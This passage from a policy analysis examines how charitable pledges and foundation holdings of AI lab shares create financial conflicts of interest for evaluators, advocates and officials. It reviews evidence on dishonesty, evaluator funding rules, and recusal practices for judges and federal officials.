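The donor should therefore ask the sponsor, before the transfer, to sell every share as soon as it can, including the shares the company adds. This standing request matters most for people who work with confidential information. An evaluator who learns that a model has failed a dangerous-capability test, and then recommends that the fund sell, may be breaking insider-trading law even though the money belongs to a charity. If the evaluator made the request months earlier, they have no decision left to make when they learn the result. The donor can also publish the sponsor's confirmation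 that it has sold the shares, which takes almost no effort and gives outsiders more information than the pledge did.

A donor-advised fund may be unable to find a buyer for shares in a company that is not yet listed. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* (2025) suggested a way round this. Manifund, a charity that runs a donation platform, would find an outside donor who had cash to give and wanted exposure to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee and the outside donor would then swap their financial interests within a system similar to a donor-advised fund. The employee could recommend grants from the cash at once, while the outside donor waited for the shares to become saleable. In Manifund's example, an employee who wants to give $100,000 to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, contributes $25,000 of stock, which a 3-for-1 match would bring to $100,000.

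Manifund proposed the swap to get money to charities sooner, but it would also have ended the employee's charitable stake in those shares without a sale. Anthropic was not very interested as of April 2025. The stake would have moved to the outside donor, who might also work in AI policy. Such a swap would therefore do the most good if the donor had no influence over the labs.

The strongest reason for a fund to keep its shares is that they may rise in value. A fund that sold $1 million of Anthropic shares at the February 2026 valuation missed roughly $3 million of gains by the November listing, and some charities would have used that money well. People who believe AI will transform the economy may expect further gains and think selling is irresponsible.

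But selling also protects the fund's grantees. If many donors who support the same causes hold the same stock, a collapse in its price would cut all their grants at once, and the first few million dollars a charity receives usually do more good than the last few. This is a good reason for such donors to diversify even if none of them has a conflict of interest. For a donor who evaluates models or advises governments on AI, this reason and the case for independence together seem to outweigh the hope of a higher price. An employee with no influence over safety or policy is more justified in keeping the shares.

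### A stake shared by people who own nothing

The Anthropic employee who made the binding pledge raised an objection that would apply even to a fund that had sold all its shares. Writing on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, the employee agreed that money pledged to charity is a source of bias. But the employee argued that colleagues' much larger pledges would go to very similar causes, so a person who gave up their own shares would still have "99% as much of an altruistic incentive" for Anthropic to succeed.

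TechCrunch estimates that employees' pledges and the company's match total about $76 billion. Suppose a tenth of that, $7.6 billion, will go to causes that a particular employee supports. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost those causes $760 million. The employee's own $20 million fund would account for $2 million of that loss, or about 0.3%. Selling the fund's shares would still leave the causes exposed to the other 99.7%.

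The company's own fund adds to the effect. Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the $83 offer price. The first 50% rise would bring the price to about $124.50 a share, and on December 4 it came within 33 cents of that. At $124.50, another 2% would be worth about $42 billion. People who hope the fund will support their cause have a reason to care about small price movements around that level, although the board could decide not to add the shares.

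Several readers disagreed with the employee, mostly about a separate claim that the equity had never noticeably been a consideration when the employee argued inside the company for something commercially costly. One reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions (see section 1). The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably suspect this, but pointed to other evidence, such as having made little effort to reduce taxes, when someone driven by the value of their shares would presumably have tried to.

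Another reader thought that if friends and colleagues are an even stronger source of bias, people should decline the equity and also plan how to deal with the social pressure. A third cared more about whether Carlsmith took equity than whether this employee did, because Carlsmith seemed more likely to end up in a position where people needed to see that he had no conflict of interest. Carlsmith suspected that many people who share his concerns should be glad, on balance, that various Anthropic employees had accepted equity, depending on how much they donated and to what.

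The reply about unnoticed bias is persuasive about the personal stake, but it doesn't address the point about shared causes, which depends on arithmetic rather than the employee's self-knowledge. If anything, it makes that point more worrying, because people are even less likely to notice a bias that comes from other people's money.

A better objection is that people don't value a colleague's gift as highly as their own. The economist James Andreoni argued in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) that donors want the cause to have the money but also enjoy being the ones who give it. A donor with their own account can choose the recipients, get to know them and receive their thanks. Colleagues might also change their minds about what to fund. So the employee's own $2 million loss probably affects their judgement much more than its 0.3% share of the total would suggest, though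 nobody has measured how much more.

The formula from section 1 also gives strange results for sums this large. If shared causes lose $760 million, a w of only 0.0008 produces a weighted loss about as large as the $630,000 in the base case, but hardly anyone feels a fall in other people's charitable funds that keenly. For most people, w must be very small for money that somebody else controls, or must shrink rapidly as the sums grow.

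Even so, the employee's argument seems partly right. It weakens the case for asking one employee to give up shares that would have gone to charity anyway, though not shares the employee plans to spend, where selling removes the whole loss. But the same reasoning applies to people who have never owned a share. An advocate at a think tank, or an academic who reviews safety claims, may have worked on a cause for 20 years and expect Anthropic's employees to spend billions on it. That person has almost the same charitable incentive as the employee, and conflict-of-interest rules based on ownership would not reveal it.

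Donors who care about AI safety also have a reason to support a rule that costs their cause $760 million in donations, because the rule might reduce the danger from AI by more than the donations would have. An impartial donor would weigh the two and often support the rule. But the rule's benefit is uncertain and the lost money is simple to calculate, so a donor could easily decide that the rule isn't worth it.

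### Experiments on dishonesty for a good cause

Researchers have tested whether people behave less honestly when somebody else benefits. Participants usually toss a coin or roll a die in private and report the result, knowing that some results pay more. The researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with the results expected by chance. If 70 of every 100 people report the winning side of a coin, about 20 of the 50 who lost the toss must have lied.

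*Self-Serving Altruism?* (2013) by Gino, Ayal and Ariely, one of the best-known papers on the subject, reported that people cheated more when others shared the benefit. It is safer not to rely on it, because other researchers have challenged data in several other papers by Francesca Gino and in one she wrote with Dan Ariely, and journals have retracted some of these papers. Gino and Ariely both deny fabricating data. In *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, Wiltermuth (2011) independently found that people were also more likely to cheat when they shared the proceeds with another person, even a stranger.

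In *Between me and we*, Klein, Thielmann and colleagues (2017) came closer to measuring w. They asked people to report coin tosses under six payment schemes. From one scheme to the next, the participant's payment fell and the benefit to social welfare rose in proportion. Both affected how often people lied, but personal profit mattered more. This suggests that the typical w is between 0 and 1, which is a wide range but rules out the common assumption that a charitable stake is harmless.

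Large reviews give reasons to expect modest effects. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Most of those studies paid the participants themselves. *The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019), a meta-analysis of 565 experiments, found substantial signs that studies with striking results were more likely to be published, so the true effect of helping others is probably smaller than the individual papers imply.

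These experiments also test whether people will report false numbers, which people in AI policy seldom need to do. An advocate who wants a lab to prosper can usually emphasise the studies that suit their case without saying anything they disbelieve. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied this kind of bias at international debating competitions that assign speakers to a side at random. Debaters shifted their beliefs about the facts towards the side they had to argue, and became more confident in its case. The shift did not disappear after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, or when the researchers increased the reward for accuracy tenfold.

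The debaters had no charity to support, so the study can't show how much a donor-advised fund would influence them. It does show that experienced debaters can change their view of the facts without expecting to profit from it, and a donor who hopes that shares in a lab will pay for malaria nets has a stronger motive than a debater who hopes to win a round. Employees who have pledged half their equity probably also care more about charity than the average participant in the coin-tossing experiments, so their w is likely to be higher than those experiments suggest. Researchers could test this directly by giving participants evidence about a company's safety record, telling a randomly chosen group that a donation to their favourite charity depends on the company's share price, and comparing that group's verdicts with the others'.

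## Foundations that hold lab shares, and the groups they pay

A donor-advised fund can sell lab shares the day it receives them. Some much larger charitable holders will probably keep theirs for years, and their grants may pay for research and advocacy about the same labs. The people who receive those grants then have some financial stake in the labs, even though they have never owned shares.

### Who controls the shares

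Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. That value looks out of date, because it is 26% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in October 2025. *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* uses a higher figure. At the roughly $850 billion valuation OpenAI reached in spring 2026, a 26% stake would be worth about $221 billion. The foundation also has a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

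The foundation's board can decide to sell its shares, but it would have to find a private buyer while OpenAI is private. The foundation appoints the company's directors through special voting rights, so it could probably sell much of its stake and stay in control. When this structure took effect in October 2025, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

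These directors oversee safety for a charity whose wealth falls when safety measures reduce OpenAI's value. A committee of the foundation's board can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. If blocking a release lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, a $180 billion stake would lose $18 billion, more than 400 times the $40.5 million the foundation had given away when the "distraction" article appeared.

Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the structure with conditions, while acknowledging concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence. One condition requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, in safety decisions. Its effect is limited, because a director who expects the foundation's money to cure diseases could sincerely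 regard protecting that money as part of the mission. OpenAI presents the foundation's financial tie to the company as an advantage, since the foundation can give more as the company grows.

Anthropic has kept money and oversight further apart. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) explains that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company (see section 3), and they choose new trustees. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the trust's special shares carry no claim on profits. The money is in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns outright and which therefore has no power over it. Anthropic's board ultimately decides when the fund sells shares and who gets the proceeds. The separation is incomplete because directors may own shares.

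In late October 2026, Anthropic had not decided how to govern the fund or who would receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026). The fund began with 5% of the company's shares, worth $70 billion at the offer price. If the price rose by 50% and the board added the further 2% described in section 5, the fund's shares would be worth about $148 billion. That is more than double the starting value, so people who hope for grants from the fund could gain more, in percentage terms, than ordinary shareholders.

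The third holder is a nonprofit that received Anthropic shares from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and once attended its board meetings as a nonvoting observer. A spokesman for the couple said they had moved their stake in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). The stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*), and it would have been worth billions by the time Anthropic listed.

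The spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell who votes its shares, who could order a sale, or whether it has already sold them. It could be a private foundation, a public charity, or a social welfare organisation, which may lobby without limit.

| Holder | Who controls the shares | Who can order a sale | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | the foundation's board, which overlaps heavily with OpenAI's | the foundation's board | health research, work on AI's risks and other causes |
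| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic, which owns the fund | Anthropic's board | not decided as of October 2026 |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit | not public | not public | not public |

The gift ended the couple's personal stake in those shares but may not have ended their charitable stake. They have supplied most of the $7 billion behind Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. People who give that much probably value a charitable dollar highly, so the gift may not have reduced their weighted stake (see section 1).

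Moskovitz has nevertheless said that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A slowdown would probably reduce the value of the shares he gave away, so his statement deserves extra weight (see section 2). A promise to sell the shares, or proof that the nonprofit has sold them, would also be useful, because he might change his mind and the nonprofit's next director might disagree with him.

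### US foundation law

Three of the stricter US tax rules for private foundations affect how they can hold shares in a lab.

The self-dealing rule forbids most transactions between a foundation and its insiders. Insiders include large donors and managers, their spouses, parents, children and grandchildren, and companies in which these people together hold more than 35% of the votes. A founder who gave lab shares to a family foundation could not buy them back, even at a fair price. An insider who breaks the rule owes a tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year until they correct the transaction, and 200% if they never do.

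Self-dealing rules protect a foundation's money from its donor, but they do little about conflicts of interest in policy or the foundation's influence on public debate. Suppose a founder's foundation pays a think tank that opposes licensing for AI labs, and the think tank helps defeat a licensing bill. The founder's remaining shares may rise in value, but the law allows benefits that are incidental to a charitable grant.

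The payout rule of about 5% a year (see section 5) shrinks a holding only slowly. A foundation that owned only lab shares and sold about 5% of them each year to pay for its grants would still own 60% of them after ten years at a steady price. If the price rose by more than about 5% a year, the dollar value of its stake would grow despite the sales.

The rule on excess business holdings comes closest to forcing a sale. As with a donor-advised fund, the foundation and its insiders together may generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting shares. If a gift puts them over the limit, the foundation usually has five years to sell the excess, and the tax authority can allow five more. The rule was meant to stop families from using foundations to keep control of a business without paying tax, so it limits the percentage of the company they can own, regardless of how much the foundation would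 lose if the share price fell. A foundation that owned 1% of Anthropic would hold about $15 billion in shares, and this rule would not require it to sell any of them.

None of the three rules clearly binds any of the holders in the table. OpenAI's nonprofit has filed its tax returns as a public charity. If it lost that status, its 26% stake would exceed the 20% limit, and it would have to pay out about $9 billion a year on assets of $180 billion. Anthropic's fund is an ordinary company rather than a charity, so the rules don't apply while it holds the shares. The rules would bind Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit only if it is a private foundation, and even then their stake would probably be far below the 20% limit.

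The rules are more likely to affect Anthropic's founders, who may set up family foundations for the shares they have pledged. Each founder owns between 1% and 2% of the company, so a foundation that received most of one founder's shares would probably stay within the limit. However, the founders' special voting share complicates the calculation.

### Executives who give to their own foundations

The best evidence on such gifts is David Yermack's *Deductio' ad absurdum* (2009), which studied large gifts of shares by chairmen and chief executives of US public companies. The gifts often came just before the company's share price fell sharply, especially when they went to the executive's own family foundation.

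A well-timed gift is valuable because the donor's tax deduction depends on the price on the day of the gift. Suppose an executive gives $10 million of shares a week before they fall by 20%. The deduction is $10 million instead of $8 million, and at 35 cents of tax saved per dollar, the executive gains $700,000 by not waiting. (The gain would be smaller for anyone who could not use the whole deduction, which for gifts of shares to a private foundation is limited to 20% of income each year.)

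Some executives may have timed their gifts well because they knew bad news was coming. Others may have backdated their gifts, waiting to see where the share price went and then claiming to have given on a better day. Yermack found patterns in the reporting delays that suggest backdating, which was easy because the law at the time allowed executives to report gifts many months late.

*Insider Giving* (2021), by Avci, Schipani and colleagues, extended the work to transactions in US public companies since 1986. They found similar timing among large outside shareholders, who seem to have received inside information, and more signs of backdating. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required officers, directors and owners of more than 10% of a company to report gifts within two business days. The rule should make backdating much harder for Anthropic's most senior people. It does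 not cover ordinary employees, former employees or outside evaluators, who may also know a model's test results before they are public.

Yermack also found that the family foundations tended to keep the shares for long periods rather than diversify, which let the executives go on voting them. Such an executive has given up the personal stake but kept the votes, the charitable stake and perhaps the social standing of a major shareholder. Dario Amodei's power to vote the shares held by two charities (see section 3) has a similar effect without a family foundation.

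The executives Yermack studied ran many kinds of business before 2009, and those who made large gifts to their own foundations were a self-selected group. Many AI donors have thought harder about where their money should go, but many also expect the shares to keep rising, so AI foundations may not diversify any sooner. A founder could remove this uncertainty by giving the shares on terms that set a deadline for selling them.

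### What grants do to advice

People at a think tank or charity that receives lab money may have no shares, pledge or consulting fee, but they still have a funding stake, which conflict-of-interest rules rarely cover. Two studies by the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues suggest that such money can influence policy.

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020) found that the charitable foundations of large US companies gave more to charities in a congressional district when its representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. This giving followed much the same pattern as the companies' political donations. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that 6.3% of the companies' charitable giving may have had a political motive. That amount was about 2.5 times what the companies' political action committees gave to candidates each year.

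*Hall of Mirrors* (2021) studied nonprofits that receive corporate grants. US agencies must normally invite public comments before they finish a rule, and officials hope to learn from comparing companies' comments with those of independent groups. Bertrand and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with records of corporate grants. A nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after receiving money from it. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments on the same rule did. When recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

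The timing makes it unlikely that long-standing agreement between companies and charities explains everything. But a company could also have funded a group that already agreed with it and lacked the staff to write a comment. The money would not have changed anyone's mind at the nonprofit. Officials would still be misled if they counted the comment as independent support, because without the money they would have heard less from that side.

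Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's equity for lobbying or political donations. The limit is worthwhile, but it would not prevent the pattern described in *Hall of Mirrors*, which studied ordinary charitable grants.

Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) made a more recent count of how often such ties occur in medicine. Their paper, *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, covers 234 meetings at which FDA advisory committees voted between 2013 and 2022. Besides scientists, these committees usually include one representative for patients and one for consumers. The researchers searched for advocacy groups that each representative led or regularly took part in during the year of the meeting, then for drug companies among each group's donors.

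At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that received money from drug companies. At 11%, the group received money from the maker of the drug under review. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers assumed that a group had no such donors if they could not find its records. Earlier research they cite found that 12% of patient groups got more than half their funding from industry.

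Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common funding stakes are but did not test whether they affected votes. Their study does show how easily rules about personal finances miss these stakes. Patient and consumer representatives seldom have direct financial ties to drug companies, and the FDA's disclosure form covers ties through organisations in a catch-all section that takes up about 2% of the form. Similarly, if a government panel on AI asked its members only about their own shares, a member from a think tank could truthfully answer "none" even if lab shareholders paid for most of the think tank's work.

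### Evaluators' rules on lab money

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, calls for outside bodies to review the company's safety claims and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. A reviewer that got half its budget from those employees might still pass a narrow test of financial interest if it owned no Anthropic shares. The requirement would be more useful if it also covered donations from employees and from funds that hold the company's shares.

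METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, has one of the strictest donation policies. It was once open to gifts from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half its funding. In March 2026, it told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter still. METR now refuses all donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of the leading AI companies. The phrase "at the direction of" also covers grants that employees recommend from donor-advised funds.

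Any workable rule would have gaps, and this one, as worded, does not cover investors, or a former employee with $10 million of shares. METR also receives money through pooled funds and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That fund's main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn has also supported calls to pause the development of advanced AI, so he is unlikely to punish METR for criticising a lab. Still, it is hard to keep lab wealth out of a field where early investors and major donors are often the same people.

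METR also depends on access to the labs' models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it. It uses a significant amount of free computing on those models for evaluations and research. This support doesn't depend on any lab's share price, so the calculation in section 1 would put the stake at zero. But a lab could withdraw its support after a hostile report, and without access to the newest models METR would have little to evaluate. A law guaranteeing access for qualified evaluators would solve this better than any policy METR could adopt.

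Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, takes the opposite approach to payment. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges the market rate. Its fee can't depend on what it finds, and it accepts no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a lab out of that lab's evaluation. Apollo owes a paying customer no special gratitude, and fees could support a much larger industry than donations can. But the customer can choose another evaluator next time, so Apollo has a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

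An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this pressure can be severe. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system on a random group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random and were paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

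The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. AI evaluators also depend more on their reputation among researchers than pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Even so, a central pool seems the most promising way to pay evaluators. Labs would contribute according to their size, and someone other than the labs would assign evaluators to models.

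Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from large labs, according to Transformer. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems learned of OpenAI's role only when it announced a high score in December 2024. Epoch later said that it should have been more open. The money may not have affected any of the problems, but the late disclosure gave people a reason to doubt the score.

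Transformer names three other groups that had published no policy by March 2026 on donations from employees of the leading labs: the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A group without a policy will find it much harder to write one after a lab employee has offered it $5 million.

### When the share price halves

Suppose a policy group has 25 staff and an annual budget of $5 million, of which $2 million (40%) comes from a funder whose only assets are lab shares. The shares then lose half their value and stay there. If the funder cuts its grants in proportion, the group loses $1 million a year, which is 20% of its budget and enough to pay five of its staff.

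How quickly a fall in the value of lab shares reduces grants depends on the funder. Many endowments base their grants on the average value of their assets over three years, which spreads out the cut. A funder could also sell enough shares to set aside a three-year grant in cash, or sell all its lab shares and buy steadier investments.

| What the funder did | Grant in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
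|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the shares, pays a fixed percentage of their current value | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Kept the shares, pays a percentage of their three-year average value | $1.67 million | $1.33 million | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| Set aside a three-year grant in cash before the fall | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $1.00 million |
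| Sold all its lab shares before the fall | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |

The group can also protect itself by keeping a reserve. Six months' spending, or $2.5 million, would cover a shortfall of $1 million a year for two and a half years. But some of its other donors may also have their wealth in lab shares. If such donors supplied another 20% of the budget, the same fall would cost the group $1.5 million.

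Few policy proposals would halve the lab's share price. A rule that lowered it by 10% would cost this group 4% of its budget, or $200,000. If the funder took offence at the group's support for the rule and stopped paying, the group would lose $2 million. A 10% chance of losing the funder therefore carries the same expected loss as a certain 10% fall in the share price. For most grantees, the donor's feelings about their work are probably a bigger source of bias than the market.

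Selling the lab shares would remove the group's exposure to the share price, which is well worth doing. But the group would still have a reason to avoid annoying a funder whose friends and former colleagues work at the lab.

### Do lab donors favour agreeable groups?

Critics expect money from lab employees to go mostly to groups that make the labs look responsible. Transformer quotes one who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". If so, groups that do technical research or advise on voluntary safety policies would grow quickly, while groups that want to stop development of more powerful models would get little. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

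This can happen even if every donor acts in good faith. Most people who work at a lab think building advanced AI carefully is better than leaving it to others, and they will naturally support groups that agree. Anthropic's employees have pledged enough money that their giving could change who takes part in the debate even if they don't intend it to, much as drug companies can by choosing which speakers to fly in (see section 2).

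However, PauseAI's lack of funding is weak evidence for the accusation against Coefficient Giving. A grantmaker might turn down a protest group because it doubts that protests work or worries about its own reputation. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without seeing the rejected applications.

Coefficient Giving's defenders can point to its record. It is the main funder of Transformer, which printed Elmore's accusation and disclosed the funding in the same article. Its predecessor, Open Philanthropy, gave money to MIRI, whose leaders want an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Its chief executive told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want [AI companies] regulating themselves". Moskovitz, its largest donor, is publicly urging the labs to slow down. This is fairly good evidence about one funder, which built its record mostly with a Facebook fortune, but much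 weaker evidence about thousands of Anthropic employees whose money comes from their own employer.

More donors would help if they disagreed with one another. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders who can correct its blind spots. But 1,000 donors who work at the same company, own the same shares and take advice from the same few grantmakers are in some ways more like a single donor. A group with five funders, only one of them connected to a lab, is better protected than a group with 200 donors from Anthropic.

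Unrestricted grants let a group decide for itself what to study, and long grants let it publish several unwelcome reports before the donor can respond. METR's *Why donate?* explains that gifts through its recommended donation platform arrive in batches without restrictions, so those donors can't attach conditions to them. Groups with either kind of grant still have to think about renewal, and one in the last year of a five-year grant may be just as careful with its donor as one that applies annually. An endowment paid in cash that the donor can't take back would remove almost all of this pressure, but few donors are willing to give up so much influence over what a group does in 20 years' time.

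The most practical defence of lab money is that there isn't enough other money. METR needs researchers whom the labs also want to hire, and lab pay has risen far beyond what most charities can offer. If the group in the example refused its lab-backed grant and found no replacement, it would have $3 million and 15 staff instead of $5 million and 25. For a group that trains researchers or studies how models work, the ten extra people may well be worth some loss of independence, particularly if other researchers can check the results.

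The same trade is much less attractive for an evaluator whose findings could delay a release, because its reports are useful only if people believe them. METR's growth suggests that an evaluator can refuse it. METR has support from large foundations, individual donors outside the labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Government money does not shrink when a lab's shares fall, but it brings pressures of its own, since ministers may want good news about an industry they are courting.

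Groups that advise on regulation fall somewhere between researchers and evaluators. A reasonable policy would be to accept lab-backed money only as cash, with several years' notice before it ends, and to take less than the group could lose without dismissing anyone. The example group has a reserve of $2.5 million and might need two years to find another donor, so its limit would be about $1.25 million a year, or 25% of its budget, which makes its present 40% too much.

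## Recusal and waivers: keeping the stake and staying out of the decision

People who can't or don't want to sell their lab shares can instead recuse themselves from decisions that affect those shares. Recusal triggers no tax, works during a lock-up and can start the same day. But it doesn't reduce the stake, so the base-case holder from section 1 still loses $630,000 if colleagues pass a rule that lowers the lab's value by 10%.

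Recusal reduces the holder's influence over the decision. An official who could have blocked the rule single-handedly is left with no more influence than an advocate, whose incentive to oppose it is far smaller (see section 1). That is a large improvement, provided the official stays out.

### How to recuse

The former Anthropic employee from section 3 joins a federal agency in January 2027 with $9 million of locked-up shares. Suppose the agency starts work on a rule that would require outside testing of new AI models.

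1. Somebody identifies the matter. It is better if an assistant or ethics officer has a list of the official's holdings and checks incoming work against it, because an official who reads every file to find out which ones to avoid has already read them.
2. The official and the ethics officer test whether the matter could affect the shares. A testing rule could delay Anthropic's releases, so it could. A contract for office furniture could not.
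3. The official withdraws from all of it. The federal statute covers advice, recommendations and investigations as well as final decisions, so the official should also skip the meetings and leave the drafts unread.
4. A superior, or someone of equal rank elsewhere, takes over. A deputy is a poor choice, because the deputy knows what the boss owns and depends on the boss for promotion.
5. The official records the date, the matter and the name of the person who took over. US law often doesn't require a written record of each recusal, but without one an outsider has nothing to check.

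### The rule for judges and the rule for officials

Under 28 U.S.C. § 455, a federal judge must withdraw from a case if the judge, a spouse or a minor child at home has a financial interest in one of the parties. ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies* quotes the statute's definition of a financial interest as a "legal or equitable interest, however small", so a single share is enough to require withdrawal. The parties can't waive the rule, but a judge who discovers the shares after doing substantial work on a case can usually sell them and stay on.

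Executive branch officials work under 18 U.S.C. § 208, the criminal statute from section 1, which has more exceptions.

| | Judges | Executive branch officials |
|---|---|---|
| Small holdings of listed shares | no exemption | exempt up to $15,000 in the parties to a specific case; for an industry-wide rule, up to $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all affected companies |
| Diversified mutual funds | normally no conflict | exempt |
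| Shares in a managed account or blind trust | still a conflict | still a conflict, until a certified trust's trustee gives notice of having sold them |
| Permission to take part anyway | not available for shares in a party | waiver from the official who made the appointment |

At the December 4 price of $114.44, an official could own 218 Anthropic shares and still help write a rule for the whole AI industry. The same isn't true of OpenAI's shares while the company is private.

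For larger holdings, the appointing official can grant a waiver after finding that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the person's service. Special government employees on federal advisory committees can qualify under an easier test, which is whether the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

The judges' rule looks harsh but is very simple to apply. A judge only has to know what they own and who the parties are, and doesn't have to estimate how a ruling would affect a share price. Even so, many judges have applied the rule incorrectly.

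### The 131 judges

In 2021, the Wall Street Journal compared the civil cases heard by roughly 700 federal judges, all of whom owned individual shares in large companies, with the judges' financial disclosures for 2010 to 2018. It found that 131 of the judges, nearly one in five, had heard a total of 685 cases in which they or a family member owned shares in a party. The Journal later raised the count to about 150 judges and more than 1,000 cases, according to Fix the Court (2025), a group that campaigns for more open courts.

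Most of the judges' explanations were mundane. One judge heard a case involving a unit of Exxon Mobil because his recusal list named only the parent company and the court's software needed an exact match. Several thought shares in an account run by a money manager didn't count. One of them, who had 36 conflicts, said of his investments, "I have preferred to stay unknowledgeable about it." In at least 18 instances, a judge correctly withdrew and the court passed the case to another judge who also owned the shares.

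The courts' administrative office replied that the 685 cases were less than 0.03% of the 2.5 million civil cases filed over the period. This is true but not very reassuring, because in most of those cases the judge owned no shares in any party. A better failure rate would be the 685 as a share of all cases in which a judge had a conflict, including those where the judge withdrew.

The Journal also looked at how the judges ruled in the 21% of cases where they had decided contested motions. Their rulings favoured their financial interests in 94 cases, went against them in 27 and were mixed in 24, so about two-thirds were favourable. The Journal did not compare these rulings with those of judges who owned no shares, so the figures don't show whether the shares influenced the rulings. Large companies can afford good lawyers, and some of their opponents here had no lawyer at all, so the companies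 might win two-thirds of such motions before any judge.

The judges also had little money at stake. The shareholding exceeded $15,000 in only 173 of the 685 cases. In the other 512, about three quarters of the total, an executive branch official with the same holding could have relied on the small-holding exemption. Most lawsuits also barely move a large company's share price. In one of the cases, Microsoft faced a possible cost of more than $45 million. That was about 0.02% of the company's value at the time, or roughly $3 on a $15,000 holding, which is unlikely to sway many judges.

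The study is therefore good evidence that recusal often fails through carelessness, but weak evidence that shares changed the rulings. Carelessness matters for AI policy because holdings there are harder to track. A judge who owns Exxon shares can at least find Exxon's name on a list, while an official with 2% of a venture fund may not know which AI companies the fund invested in last month.

### What the courts changed

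The courts had begun requiring automated conflict checks years before the Journal's report, and a U.S. Courts account of that decision quotes the responsible committee as admitting that screening "is not foolproof". The Center for Public Integrity had also found that, despite the checks, appellate judges sat in 24 cases while they owned stock in a party.

In March 2022 the judiciary's policymaking body tightened the policy. Under the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, courts must now check for conflicts when they assign a case, at least weekly after that, and whenever a judge's list of holdings changes. They must also take reasonable steps to get the names of parent companies from the parties, a step that might have caught the Exxon error. A U.S. Courts summary describes a model certificate that judges submit twice a year to confirm they have reviewed their family's holdings and updated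 their lists. A law passed the same year requires judges to report their trades publicly.

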